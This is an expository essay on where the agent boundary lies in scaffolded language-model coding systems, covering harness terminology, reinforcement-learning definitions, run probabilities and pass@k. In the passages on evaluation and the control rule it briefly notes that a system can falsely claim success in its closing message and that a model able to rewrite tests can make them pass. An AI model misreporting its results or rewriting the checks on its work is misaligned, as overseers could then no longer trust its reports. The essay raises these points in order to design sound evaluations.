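# Where the agent ends in a scaffolded language-model system

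## The parts of a scaffolded system and the question of where the agent ends

A language model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. By itself it keeps no memory between calls, and it cannot open a file or run a program. To make it do such tasks, developers surround it with ordinary software that builds its input, carries out the operations it writes down, keeps records and ends the process. This software is the scaffold, which many writers in 2026 call a harness. A model and its scaffold, running as one program, form a scaffolded system. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are scaffolded systems that write and edit software at a user's request.

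People usually call a scaffolded language-model system an AI agent, but the name doesn't specify which parts act. The model's fixed weights come from one company's training run, while the instructions around them may come from another company, the stored notes from an earlier session, and the helper programs from volunteers who don't know of the product. An agent boundary divides these parts into the agent and its environment, the surroundings in which it acts. Current technical writing draws that boundary in several places.

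### Agent and environment in reinforcement learning

The word "agent" came to this field from reinforcement learning, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto call the learner and decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment.

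The two exchange signals in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives some representation of the environment's state, $S_t$, and selects an action, $A_t$. One step later it receives a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, together with a new state, $S_{t+1}$. Where the signal shows only part of the situation, as it usually does for a program that reads text, researchers speak of an observation. A policy is the agent's way of choosing: for any situation, it gives the probability of each possible action. The return is the quantity that good choices make large. In the simplest case it is the sum of the rewards up to a final step $T$:

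$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

Similarly, the function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ describes the environment by giving the probability of landing in state $s'$ with reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, so that its return equals the result of the game. Sutton and Barto advise against adding rewards for capturing pieces, because the program might then capture pieces but lose the game.

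These definitions do not fix where the agent ends. Sutton and Barto count a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment, even though they are inside the robot, and they treat a person's muscles and skeleton the same way. As a general rule, they place anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily in the environment. The calculation of the reward always belongs there because it defines the task. They also allow that the boundary "can be located at different places for different purposes". In an exercise on driving, they suggest that a driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tires, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these levels or whether the choice is free, but do not answer the question in the chapter. In practice, they say, choosing the states, actions and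 rewards determines the boundary.

### A coding system with a bug to fix

Suppose a website lets people log in with an empty password, a bug that Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses as a sample task. A developer types into a coding system, "Logins succeed when the password field is empty. Fix this." This message is the user request. The product's maker has already written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes running the tests before finishing. A memory file holds notes from earlier sessions, including which folder contains the login code. The code is in a repository, the project's collection of files.

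The system has several ways to work on those files. A shell executes typed commands. A test runner runs the project's automated tests and reports which ones fail. A search sub-agent, which is a separate model run with its own input, can look for a piece of code and send back a short answer. The control loop, the code that repeatedly calls the model, sits between these parts and the model. For each call, it assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at that step. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists similar parts for his own small coding system, and adds the code that shortens old material so that the context does not overflow.

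In one step of the run, the model has already read the login code and written a change to it, and the control loop now builds the next context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this stage in OpenAI's product. The program sends a list of instructions, tool descriptions and messages, and each message has a role that determines how much weight it should get. The user's request follows a description of the permitted file and network access, the user's standing instructions and the name of the current folder. The record of earlier tool calls comes after the request. In the login example, the control loop also copies the memory file into the context.

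The model reads only this context. It writes a request to run a shell command that starts the two login tests. Choosing that command is all the model does in this step. The control loop then checks the request against its own rules. In Raschka's system, the code checks whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, whether the user must approve and whether the file path is inside the project. Only a request that passes goes to the shell.

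The shell reads the command and starts the test runner, which reads the repository and reports that the login page still accepts an empty password. The control loop adds the model's request and the test report to the record, perhaps shortening a long report, and the next step begins. The system prompt and the user request have supplied text throughout but changed nothing. The search sub-agent has not been used, but if the model had called it, its answer would have entered the context in the same way as the test report.

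Whether a run ends depends on both the model's output and a rule in the loop. Codex repeats the cycle until the model produces a message for the user and no further tool request. Trivedy (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes the Ralph loop, in which code instead intercepts the model's attempt to finish and supplies the original prompt again with a fresh context. The same output that ends a Codex run would start another round there.

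In ordinary use, nobody computes a reward for any of this. A tester could give a reward of 1 if both login tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise, and the return would be that single number. The tester would have to check the repository to determine it. Anthropic distinguishes the record of what a system wrote from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment, because a system can claim success in its closing message when it has not succeeded.

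### Three places to draw the line

Under the model boundary, only the model is the agent. Its observation is the context, and its action is the text it writes. The control loop is part of the environment, like the repository.

Under the system boundary, the agent is the model together with its scaffold, including the prompts and the memory store (here, the memory file). Its observations are user messages and tool output, and its actions are the commands that the control loop lets through. If the loop rejects a command, the agent considered an action and dropped it, whereas under the model boundary the agent acted and the environment blocked the action. Hugging Face's account of a policy fits the system boundary best, because in that account part of the policy is in the model's weights and the rest of the behavior comes from the prompts, tools, memory and execution loop.

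The wide boundary adds the tools and sub-agents. The shell and the test runner are then something like the agent's hands, and its actions are the changes it makes to the repository and the messages it sends to the developer.

| Part of the coding system | Model boundary | System boundary | Wide boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | agent | agent | agent |
| System prompt | environment | agent | agent |
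| Context | environment | agent | agent |
| Memory file | environment | agent | agent |
| Control loop | environment | agent | agent |
| Shell | environment | environment | agent |
| Test runner | environment | environment | agent |
| Search sub-agent | environment | environment | agent |
| User request | environment | environment | environment |
| Code repository | environment | environment | environment |

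Some entries in the table are less clear-cut than they look. The user request comes from outside the agent wherever the boundary is drawn, but the control loop copies it into the context, and under the system boundary that copy is inside the agent. The memory file may be on the same disk as the repository, or even in the same folder, so only its use distinguishes it from the project's other files. The tests are repository files, but the program that runs them is a tool.

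### How current sources use "scaffold" and "harness"

Trivedy, who writes for LangChain, a company that makes software for building these systems, gives the shortest formula: "Agent = Model + Harness". His harness is all the code, configuration and execution logic outside the model, including the system prompt, control loop, tools, file system and sandbox (an isolated space in which commands run). His agent therefore includes at least everything inside the wide boundary. In a talk recorded in Sequoia Capital's *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*, LangChain's chief executive names three main parts instead of two: a model, some context and an orchestrating harness.

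Hugging Face's glossary separates two layers that Trivedy groups together. The scaffold is the layer that shapes behavior: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the parsing of the model's replies and the management of context. The harness is the execution layer, which calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. In the bug-fixing system, the instruction to run the tests would be part of the scaffold, and the code that starts the shell would be part of the harness. Hugging Face acknowledges that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for the whole, and recommends the finer distinction mainly for work such as training, where engineers have to reason about the two layers separately. Anthropic's testing guide uses "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms and reserves "evaluation harness" for the separate software that sets tasks and grades results.

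Raschka defines the agent as the decision-making loop that the model drives and the harness as the software around it, but says he will use "coding agent" and "coding harness" somewhat interchangeably. Bolin goes further, writing of "our agent (or 'harness')" and describing an agent that prepares the prompt, queries the model and executes the tool call. Here "agent" means the program without the model, which is almost exactly the part that the model boundary excludes from the agent.

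OpenAI's publications disagree about what the harness includes. Nineteen days after Bolin's article, the company published *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), which describes a software product built without hand-written code. Most of the article concerns the workspace: the layout of the repository, a short file of instructions, design documents, automatic style checks, and logs that Codex can search. A commentary on the software writer Martin Fowler's site, also titled *Harness Engineering*, notes that the article uses the word "harness" only once outside its title. That one use refers to evaluation harnesses, in a list of things the coding system produced. If "harness engineering" means the work the article describes, then the main object of harness design is the repository, which all three boundaries in the table leave in the environment.

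OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a page of developer documentation, defines the harness more narrowly. The harness handles the control loop, model calls, tool routing and the state of the run. Everything that touches files or executes commands is classed as "compute". OpenAI separates the two for security, so that a company can keep passwords and audit logs away from where model-written commands run. This division does not match the system boundary either. The memory feature on the same page needs the sandbox's shell, which suggests that the memory file is stored on the compute side.

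Academic surveys mostly cover what a tool is rather than where the agent ends. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from a definition of tool use in animals and concludes that a program used by a language model is external to the model and part of the environment. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as the agent's core, equipped with memory, sensors and actuators, and treats tools as the usual interface to the environment. An interface can go on either side of the agent's boundary. Someone who sees a test runner as a sense organ may place it inside the agent, but Sutton and Barto place even a robot's sensors outside.

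### An installed program as the doubtful case

GitHub's command-line program, which was not written for the coding system, gives a concrete example of the disagreement. Suppose the system prompt also asks for a pull request, a proposal to merge the finished change into the main code. The model can make one by running GitHub's program from the shell. If the program isn't installed, the shell returns an error, and the run may end with a correct fix that nobody sees.

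Trivedy makes the harness responsible for installing such programs in advance, and he names command-line tools for version control and testing, so by his formula the GitHub program is part of the agent. OpenAI's documentation lists installed packages with the sandbox, outside the harness. Wang and colleagues place the program in the environment. Hugging Face's narrow definitions cover a tool's description and the code that routes calls to it, but not the program that runs. In *Where Does the Harness End?*, the blogger wangtian24 asks whether this program, access keys and file permissions belong to the harness, but doesn't reach a firm answer.

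The wide boundary does not settle the case on its own, because "tool" is not precisely defined. Through a shell, the model can start any program on the machine. If each of them counts as a tool, the agent includes nearly everything on the machine except the user's files. Counting only the programs that the scaffold offers to the model by name and description is more workable. The shell then belongs to the wide agent, and the GitHub program, which the shell starts, belongs to the environment. This rule is somewhat arbitrary, because a developer who wraps the same program in a named tool moves it inside the agent without changing what it does.

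### What depends on the choice

Where we draw the agent's boundary affects whose goal we think it is pursuing, what a test score measures and who is responsible for a failure. The developer asked for a repair, the system prompt demands tests, and a Ralph loop would keep the work going after the model had tried to finish, so the goal of fixing the bug could belong to the model, to the scaffold or only to the two together. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers who see a benchmark result change by a few percentage points and cannot tell why, and Anthropic holds that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the harness and model working together. A customer of OpenAI's *Agents API* supplies the tools and chooses where commands run, while OpenAI manages the orchestration and the shortening of the context, so a faulty login fix could originate in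 a part that either of them controls. wangtian24 points out that if "harness" means only the code, the engineer who built it is not responsible when a missing program makes the run fail.

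## What changes when the boundary is moved, and what does not

Moving the agent boundary changes which parts of a system we call the agent, but not how those parts behave. The coding system from the login example sends the same contexts to the same model and runs the same commands wherever we draw the boundary. Some of the quantities people care about therefore cannot depend on the boundary, but others do. Writing out the probability of a run shows which ones do.

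### The probability of a run

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), a paper on defending language-model systems against attacks, divides the harness into two functions. One builds the context from the task, the history and stored material. The other turns the model's output into an operation.

Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened in a run before step $t$. The scaffold builds the context $c_t$ with probability $C(c_t \mid h_t)$, and the model then writes the text $y_t$ with probability $M(y_t \mid c_t)$. The rest of the world answers with $o_t$, such as a test report, with probability $W(o_t \mid h_t, y_t)$. For now, $W$ includes the control loop's check of the model's request. A run $\tau$ of $T$ steps has the probability

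$$P(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} C(c_t \mid h_t)\; M(y_t \mid c_t)\; W(o_t \mid h_t, y_t)$$

The middle factor depends only on the context because the model has no other input. The first factor is usually 1 for one context and 0 for all others, since ordinary code builds the same context from the same history. It takes values between 0 and 1 if the scaffold selects notes at random or uses another model to shorten the record.

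Suppose the memory file in the login example is too long to copy in full, and the scaffold includes the note about the login folder with probability 0.9. Given that note, the model requests the two login tests with probability 0.5, and the test runner is certain to report a failure. The step therefore has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45. Under the system boundary, the agent finds the note and requests the tests with probability 0.45, and the environment reports the failure with probability 1. Under the model boundary, the environment supplies the note with probability 0.9, the agent requests the tests with probability 0.5, and the environment reports the failure with probability 1. Both descriptions multiply the same three numbers.

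The same holds for a whole run. The system boundary groups $C$ with $M$ as the agent's policy. The model boundary leaves $M$ as the policy and makes $C$ part of the environment, which responds to each output and then builds the next context. The control loop's check can move in the same way if we split it off from $W$ as a fourth factor. A reward for the whole run does not depend on the grouping either, so the expected reward stays the same. The general reason, given by Jiang (2019) in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, is that we can estimate the expected return of a fixed policy by running it many times and averaging the rewards, without deciding where the agent ends.

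Recent papers differ on whether the first factor belongs to the agent or to its environment. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) defines the agent as a model coupled to a harness and lists context construction among the harness's jobs. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the harness as a "cognitive environment" in which the model's reasoning takes place. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* puts the harness inside the agent but leaves persistent memory outside, so the agent includes the function that reads the memory file but not the file itself. None of these choices changes the product above.

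Moving the boundary changes what counts as an action and what counts as a state. The action is the model's text under the model boundary, and the command that the control loop lets through under the system boundary. The value function, which gives the expected return from each state onward, changes as a result. Suppose the scaffold shortens two different histories to the same context. Under the model boundary the agent is in the same state in both cases, with one value, but under the system boundary it is in two states, which may have different values. The optimal policy also changes, because it is the best of the policies available to the agent, and those depend on the boundary.

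### A system that tries three times

A simple retry rule makes these differences concrete. A model repairs the login bug correctly with probability 0.4 per attempt. The scaffold checks each repair, never makes a mistake in checking, and allows up to three attempts. It submits the first correct repair. The system fails only if all three attempts fail, so it succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^3 = 1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$$

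Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, call this kind of quantity pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct. The table compares the two boundaries, assuming the context shows how many attempts remain.

| Quantity | Model boundary | System boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward for the run | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| One action | one proposed repair | one submitted repair, after up to three tries |
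| Chance that one action is correct | 0.4 | 0.784 |
| Value after one failed attempt | 0.64 | none, because the attempt is internal |
| Value after two failed attempts | 0.4 | none, because the attempt is internal |
| Best policy sought over | the model's outputs, with the scaffold fixed | the model's outputs and the scaffold's rules |

The agent's ability is therefore 0.4 under the model boundary, where the three attempts are something the environment allows. Under the system boundary it is 0.784, because retrying is something the agent does. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) similarly enlarges the action by letting a policy output $k$ answers at once and giving it the highest reward among them.

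The success rate is also 0.784 under the wide boundary, but the explanation for it may differ. If the scaffold relies on the test runner to check repairs, and the tests pass one wrong repair in ten, some runs end early on a wrong repair and the success rate falls to about 0.733. Under the wide boundary, the test runner is part of the agent, so the agent has become less able, whereas under the system boundary the agent is unchanged and its environment is worse.

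The step from 0.4 to 0.784 also requires a success probability of 0.4 on every task. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a standard inequality to show that the average pass@k is at most the value computed from the average success rate. The gap can be large. A model that always solves 40% of tasks and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 0.4, and its pass@3 is also 0.4.

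Illustrating the best policy requires a slightly richer example. Suppose the faulty password check is in the login page's code in 60% of projects and in the server's code in 40%. The model must choose one place to repair, with no evidence about which is right, and it carries out either repair perfectly. With one attempt, it should always repair the page, which succeeds with probability 0.6.

Suppose the scaffold now allows three attempts but sends the same context each time, with no record of earlier failures. Always repairing the page still has a success rate of 0.6. Choosing the page or the server with equal probability has a success rate of 0.5 with one attempt but 0.875 with three. The best mixture, about 55% page and 45% server, gives about 0.879. That is the optimum under the model boundary, where the scaffold is a fixed part of the environment. Under the system boundary, the scaffold's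 rules can also be optimized, and one possible rule copies the failed attempt into the next context. A model that reads this record can repair the page first and the server second, which raises the success rate to 1. Under the model boundary, the same improvement counts as moving the agent to an easier environment.

Training experiments show that the number of attempts changes which policy is best. Walder and Karkhanis trained models with a reward based on the best of $k$ samples and tested them on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Given eight attempts, a Gemma 2 model trained for eight scored 42.6, while the same model trained for one scored 37.1. Given one attempt, they scored 20.7 and 22.2. Training a Llama 3.1 model for eight attempts instead of one raised its score by 3.6 points at eight attempts and lowered it by 2.5 at one. The loss may be avoidable, since the abstract reports that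 changing $k$ during training often gives strong results both with one attempt and with several.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* offers a reason for the conflict. Training for pass@k gives more weight to tasks on which the model rarely succeeds. The weight is the slope of $1-(1-p)^k$, which is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. With three attempts, the weight is about 2.7 for a task with $p = 0.05$ and 0.03 for a task with $p = 0.9$. Changes that help on the difficult tasks can then reduce the average single-attempt success rate.

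Current work on scaffolds differs in which parts of the system it optimizes. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) keeps the model fixed and searches for the harness with the highest expected score. *WHALE* (2026) seeks the best pair of model and harness but improves them in turns, and notes that each change affects the policy on which the other operates. *AT-AT* (2026) optimizes a harness, then holds it fixed and optimizes the tools, which it nevertheless calls environmental. So a component's label does not show whether the developers could change it. In *JoMoHa* (2026), one trained policy writes the harness for another that solves the task. Even its comparison condition without a harness keeps a basic program to execute the model's output; a model needs some such program to act in the world.

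### Jiang's two descriptions of one learner

Jiang studied the same problem before language models had scaffolds, in programs that learn to play Atari games. These programs usually shrink the game's high-resolution screen image before a neural network processes it. If the shrinking step belongs to the environment, the agent observes small images; if it belongs to the agent, the agent observes the full screen. The network does the same calculations in both cases. However, $Q^\star$, the function that gives the best achievable return after each action in each state, generally differs because the two agents observe different states. A theorem that assumes the network can represent $Q^\star$ may therefore apply under one description but not the other.

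His smallest example is a one-step problem with two equally likely contexts, A and B. The only action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and the learner's single prediction function gives 0.5 in both. In the second description, the problem has one context, the action gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the prediction is again 0.5. A learner that cannot tell A from B receives the same data and makes the same predictions under both descriptions.

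A standard guarantee for the average reward $v$ of the learned policy has the form

$$v \geq v^\star - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

Here $v^\star$ is the best average reward, which is 0.5, and $C$ measures how well the data cover the actions, which is 1 because there is only one action. (This $C$ is unrelated to context construction.) The sampling and fitting error $\epsilon$ is 0 in the example. The term $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average squared gap between the true reward and the learner's closest prediction. With two contexts, the gap is 0.5 in each, so $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is 0.25 and the guarantee is $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$. With one context, the prediction matches the average reward, so the gap is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5.

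The two guarantees are consistent, since the learner does obtain 0.5 on average. The lower one is useless because no reward can be below 0. But an engineer who relied on it would think that the learner might do badly, purely because of how somebody had described the problem.

An analysis is boundary-invariant when its assumptions and its notion of the best result stay the same wherever we draw the boundary. According to Jiang, a sufficient condition is that the analysis uses states and actions only through the learner's own prediction functions, and averages those predictions only over data that the learner could naturally encounter. The prediction for each data point is then the same under every boundary. Instead of assuming that predictions are right in each state, the analysis can assume that they are right on average, and add a condition that lets ordinary error minimization find those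 predictions. The constant prediction of 0.5 passes this test in both versions, and the guarantee is 0.5 in both.

The restrictions are necessary because without them an analysis could still depend on the boundary indirectly. For example, a function that equals 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere would let an analyst pick out that state, which exists only under some boundaries. Jiang concedes that his condition is not perfectly rigorous, and he does not recommend giving up boundary-dependent analyses, which are mathematically easier.

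Jiang's most extreme boundary puts the computer's random number generator in the state that the agent observes. Every game then becomes deterministic, and the optimal policy is that of an agent that knows all future chance events. Jiang constructs a problem in which a learner without such knowledge gains nothing from copying a policy that relies on it. The last step leads to one of two hidden states, each of which rewards a different action. An agent that sees the hidden state always gets full reward, however badly it has played before, so it has no reason to play the earlier steps well. Something similar could happen if a developer trained a model on records from a system whose scaffold supplied more information than the model will have when deployed.

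What counts as restarting a run also depends on the boundary. Some planning methods return a simulated game to an earlier state, either by restoring the computer's memory or by repeating the earlier actions. Jiang points out that each is a valid reset for a different boundary. A developer who restores an old context in the coding system without restoring the repository has reset the model's observation but not its environment.

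These results concern algorithms that learn value functions, and they do not predict how much a scaffold changes a language model's performance. They support the narrower rule that, although an average reward can be reported without stating the agent's boundary, any claim that the agent is optimal or close to it must state that boundary.

### Agency relative to a reference frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to whether a system is an agent at all. It defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Drawing largely on a 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, it requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate in the system, a goal or norm, and behavior that adapts in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that each of these four conditions depends on a commitment,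 and it calls the collection of commitments needed to judge whether a system meets them a reference frame.

Niels Bohr gave an example, later recorded by Oskar Klein, of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of what the person uses to act and observe. Anna Harutyunyan's 2020 essay *What Is an Agent?* reportedly notes that we could plausibly draw the boundary around the person with or without the stick. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) repeats a broader complaint from the same essay, that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment, with states, actions and rewards, but no standard model of an agent. This helps explain why the textbook definitions leave the boundary open.

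The remaining conditions for agency raise similar problems. A wall could count as "acting" when a wrecking ball knocks it over, although the energy came from the ball. Methods that look for the source of action in a causal model give answers that depend on which variables the model contains. Goals are even harder to identify, since a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A reward that is zero for every outcome fits any behavior, so an observer needs some further principle to pick out the meaningful goals.

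Whether an agent adapts depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts in one sense but not in another, since the rule never changes. In the coding system, whether the rule changes depends on the boundary. The model's weights are fixed during ordinary use, so under the model boundary the agent's rule is the same in every session, but under the system boundary, notes in the memory file can change the rule from one session to the next.

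Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame. They call their argument purely philosophical and provide neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. Harutyunyan has since moved further from the idea of a fixed boundary. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup object to a strict separation of agent and environment and propose studying how well the two fit together. They are interested in actions that organize a workspace, much as a coding system might write notes for its next session. The factorization above still holds under this objection, because each factor may depend on the previous ones and on changes that earlier outputs made to the files.

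### Whether a choice of frame is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues also say that the commitments in a frame are arbitrary. That claim needs more support than the claim that agency depends on them. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but the choice isn't arbitrary when we are checking a speed limit, which applies to speed relative to the road. The car's speed relative to another car may be accurate, but it is irrelevant to the limit.

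Their examples support calling the choice "arbitrary" in the sense that facts about the system alone do not settle it, but not in the sense that no choice is better than any other, even for a given purpose. The activity gives a reason to include the stick or leave it out, since a walker in the dark uses the stick to find the path, whereas someone checking it for cracks observes the stick itself. The two answers about adaptation come from two meanings of the word, and once we have chosen a meaning, the system either adapts or does not.

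The argument about goals is stronger. Heating and cooling the room would reveal whether the thermostat responds to temperature, and the paper notes that behavior leaves the reward undetermined "without intervention". But the zero reward fits the results of any experiment, so we still need a principle for excluding it. The paper mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is useful to treat certain systems as agents, and suggests turning this into a rule based on predictive or explanatory power. A frame chosen by that rule would depend on a purpose, but it would not be arbitrary in the stronger sense.

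Bohr (1928), in *The quantum postulate and the recent development of atomic theory*, uses "arbitrary" in the weaker sense. He calls observation arbitrary in so far as it depends on which objects are included in the observed system, and treats the point at which the concept of observation enters as "a question of convenience". In the same passage he recalls that, in relativity theory, observers who assign different times and places still agree on which events coincide. His subject was atoms, which observation disturbs, so the comparison with software is only an analogy. Still, people who draw the agent boundary differently can similarly agree on the whole record of contexts, model outputs, tool reports and rewards.

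Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. A good principle would have to start from a stated question, such as which part to improve, because a boundary's usefulness depends on its purpose. It should exclude some boundaries and give the same result for systems that behave identically. Counting only named tools as parts of the agent fails this last requirement, as the case of GitHub's program showed. A comparison between two systems would also have to use the same boundary for both. People must be able to apply the principle with the evidence they have, which is difficult when a company doesn't disclose how it constructs the model's context.

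*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) counts the whole harness as part of the agent, but distinguishes scaffolding that is independent of the environment, such as shell access and general context management, from scaffolding designed for a particular family of environments. One way to draw the boundary is to adapt this distinction and include in the agent only what stays the same when the environment changes. In the coding system, the agent would then include the instruction to run the tests, because it applies to every repository, and the code that loads the notes about the login folder, but not the notes themselves.

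A developer can test this rule by moving the system to another project and seeing which parts need replacing, but the result depends on the range of projects. If the system only works on one website, its notes about that site never need replacing and so count as part of the agent. Tools that the system writes during a run, which the paper allows, are also hard to classify, because they are specific to the task but did not come with the environment. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its surroundings. On that view, a principle would also have to specify the time at which it applies.

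## Drawing the line by control and by what is trained

People can draw the agent boundary in several places without changing what a system does, so a rule for placing it has to use something other than the system's behavior. Reinforcement learning offers two candidates. The control rule ends the agent where its control ends, and the training rule counts whatever training adjusts as the agent. The two rules classify several parts of the bug-fixing system differently, including the model's weights.

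### The control rule, part by part

The control rule comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. They write that the boundary marks the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge", so knowing how something works does not bring it inside the agent. For example, a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

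To apply the rule, we must first choose a candidate agent whose control we will measure. If we choose the model, we check which parts of the coding system it could set to any value during a run. Suppose the shell lets it write to every file in the project folder, including the memory file, but nowhere else.

| Part of the coding system | What the model can do to it during a run | Result |
|---|---|---|
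| System prompt | nothing | environment |
| Context | add text, but the control loop decides what stays | environment |
| Memory file | replace it with any text | agent |
| Code repository | replace any file with any text | agent |
| Shell and test runner | start them, but not alter their code | environment |
| Search sub-agent | choose the question, but not the answer | environment |
| Control loop | send it requests, but not alter its code | environment |
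| Model's weights | nothing | environment |

Some of these results are odd. The login code that the developer asked the agent to repair becomes part of the agent. The tests do too, because they are repository files, and a model that can rewrite them can also control whether they pass. A tester can keep the reward outside the agent's control, as Sutton and Barto require, by running a separate copy of the tests after the agent finishes.

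The control rule counts the memory file as part of the agent only because the model has permission to change it without approval. If the developer turns on a setting that requires the user to approve each change, the file becomes part of the environment, even though the model and the notes are the same. The rule also places the weights in the environment because the model cannot change them during a run, although they determine how likely it is to write any given text.

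One reply to the result about files is to read "absolute control" strictly. A write command can fail because the disk is full, the control loop blocks it or the user declines. The model has absolute control only over the text it produces, so the memory file and the repository are both outside the agent. This fits Sutton and Barto's treatment of muscles, which they place in the environment even though a person normally moves an arm at will. But the strict reading draws the boundary around the model in every system, whatever its scaffold, so it can't help decide whether the memory file is closer to the agent than the login code is.

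The best reply about the weights is that they specify what the agent is, rather than being something it has or faces. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an agent as a function that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible action, and it draws no real distinction between an agent and a policy. On this definition, whether the function can change its own weights is irrelevant to where the agent ends. However, the paper defines agents relative to an interface, a chosen set of actions and observations. If the actions are pieces of text and the history is the series of contexts, the weights specify the function. If the actions are the commands that the control loop lets through, the weights, the prompts and the loop together specify it. The reply therefore puts the weights inside the agent, but the rest of the boundary depends on which interface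 is chosen.

Another reply is that Sutton and Barto had a learning agent in mind. Such an agent changes its own policy, so its weights are within its control. The coding system's model has finished training, and the product doesn't include the algorithm that adjusted its weights. The control rule may give a strange answer here because it was written for an agent that includes its learning algorithm.

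Sutton and Barto also allow several agents to operate in one robot, each with its own boundary, so that a high-level agent's decisions form part of a lower-level agent's state. We can therefore apply the test again, this time treating the control loop as the agent. The loop controls what goes into the context and can reject any request from the model. Under this choice of agent, the context is inside the agent and the model is part of the environment.

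### Is the scaffold environment?

The blogger Architecture Musings, in *Why I Reject the Equation Agent = LLM + Harness*, compares the harness to the environment in reinforcement learning. In this comparison, the agent takes an action, the harness runs the code in a sandbox and returns the result, and automatic tests show whether the agent is on the right path. The blogger likens the harness to a mirror and argues that interpreting the signals and planning what to do next remain the agent's job. The essay circulates in a condensed version on the site BestHub, which shows the link to the original only to signed-in readers, so some of the wording may be the site's.

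This line differs slightly from the model boundary, because the essay's agent includes memory and tool use as well as the language model. The essay also argues that if engineers come to define an agent as a model plus a harness, they may keep adding fixed rules to the harness instead of improving the model's reasoning. That may be a reason to avoid the definition, but it is not evidence that the definition is wrong about current systems.

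*Externalization in LLM Agents* calls the harness a "cognitive environment". It treats the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance, and explicitly avoids stronger claims about what an agent is.

The main objection is that the scaffold selects and carries out the system's actions as well as returning feedback. The model can only express the intent to call a tool, as Hugging Face puts it. The control loop then executes or rejects the request, and may retry or stop the run.

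Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, develop this objection with ideas from control theory, the study of how one system steers another. They treat the harness as the controller and call the model "open-loop" because it has no feedback path of its own. Everything the model sees or remembers during a run comes through the harness.

They define three quantities and attribute them to the harness. Stability means that the run is not expected to move further from its goal at any step. Context drift measures how far the context has moved from its starting contents. Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting a fault and a correction reaching the model. If the test runner crashes at step 10 and the control loop reports the crash at step 13, the lag is 3, and the model has spent those steps acting on false information.

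The objection succeeds against the mirror comparison, because a component that makes decisions is more than a mirror. The essay itself says that today's harnesses may contain hard-coded error handling, and it warns against a harness that "monopolizes decision branches". But Zhang and colleagues' argument does not show that the scaffold is inside the agent, since an environment can also block actions and limit what an agent sees.

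Zhang and colleagues' vocabulary doesn't settle where the agent ends either. In a footnote, Sutton and Barto explain that they say agent, environment and action where engineers say controller, controlled system and control signal. By that translation, if the harness is the controller, it is the agent, and the model is part of what it controls. But Zhang and colleagues also call the model a policy, which would put it inside the agent. They go too far when they attribute the response to faults to the harness alone. In the login example, the control loop delivers the failed test report, but the model determines what to repair, and a better model could make a better repair from the same report.

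The word "scaffold" covers parts with different roles, so the dispute has no single answer. The code that relays a test report provides feedback, as Architecture Musings claims, but the code that rejects commands, retries and stops the run helps select the system's actions.

### What training adjusts

The training rule avoids questions about control because it depends on how a system came to behave as it does. Under this rule, the agent in a reinforcement learning experiment is the part that changes in response to reward while the rest stays fixed.

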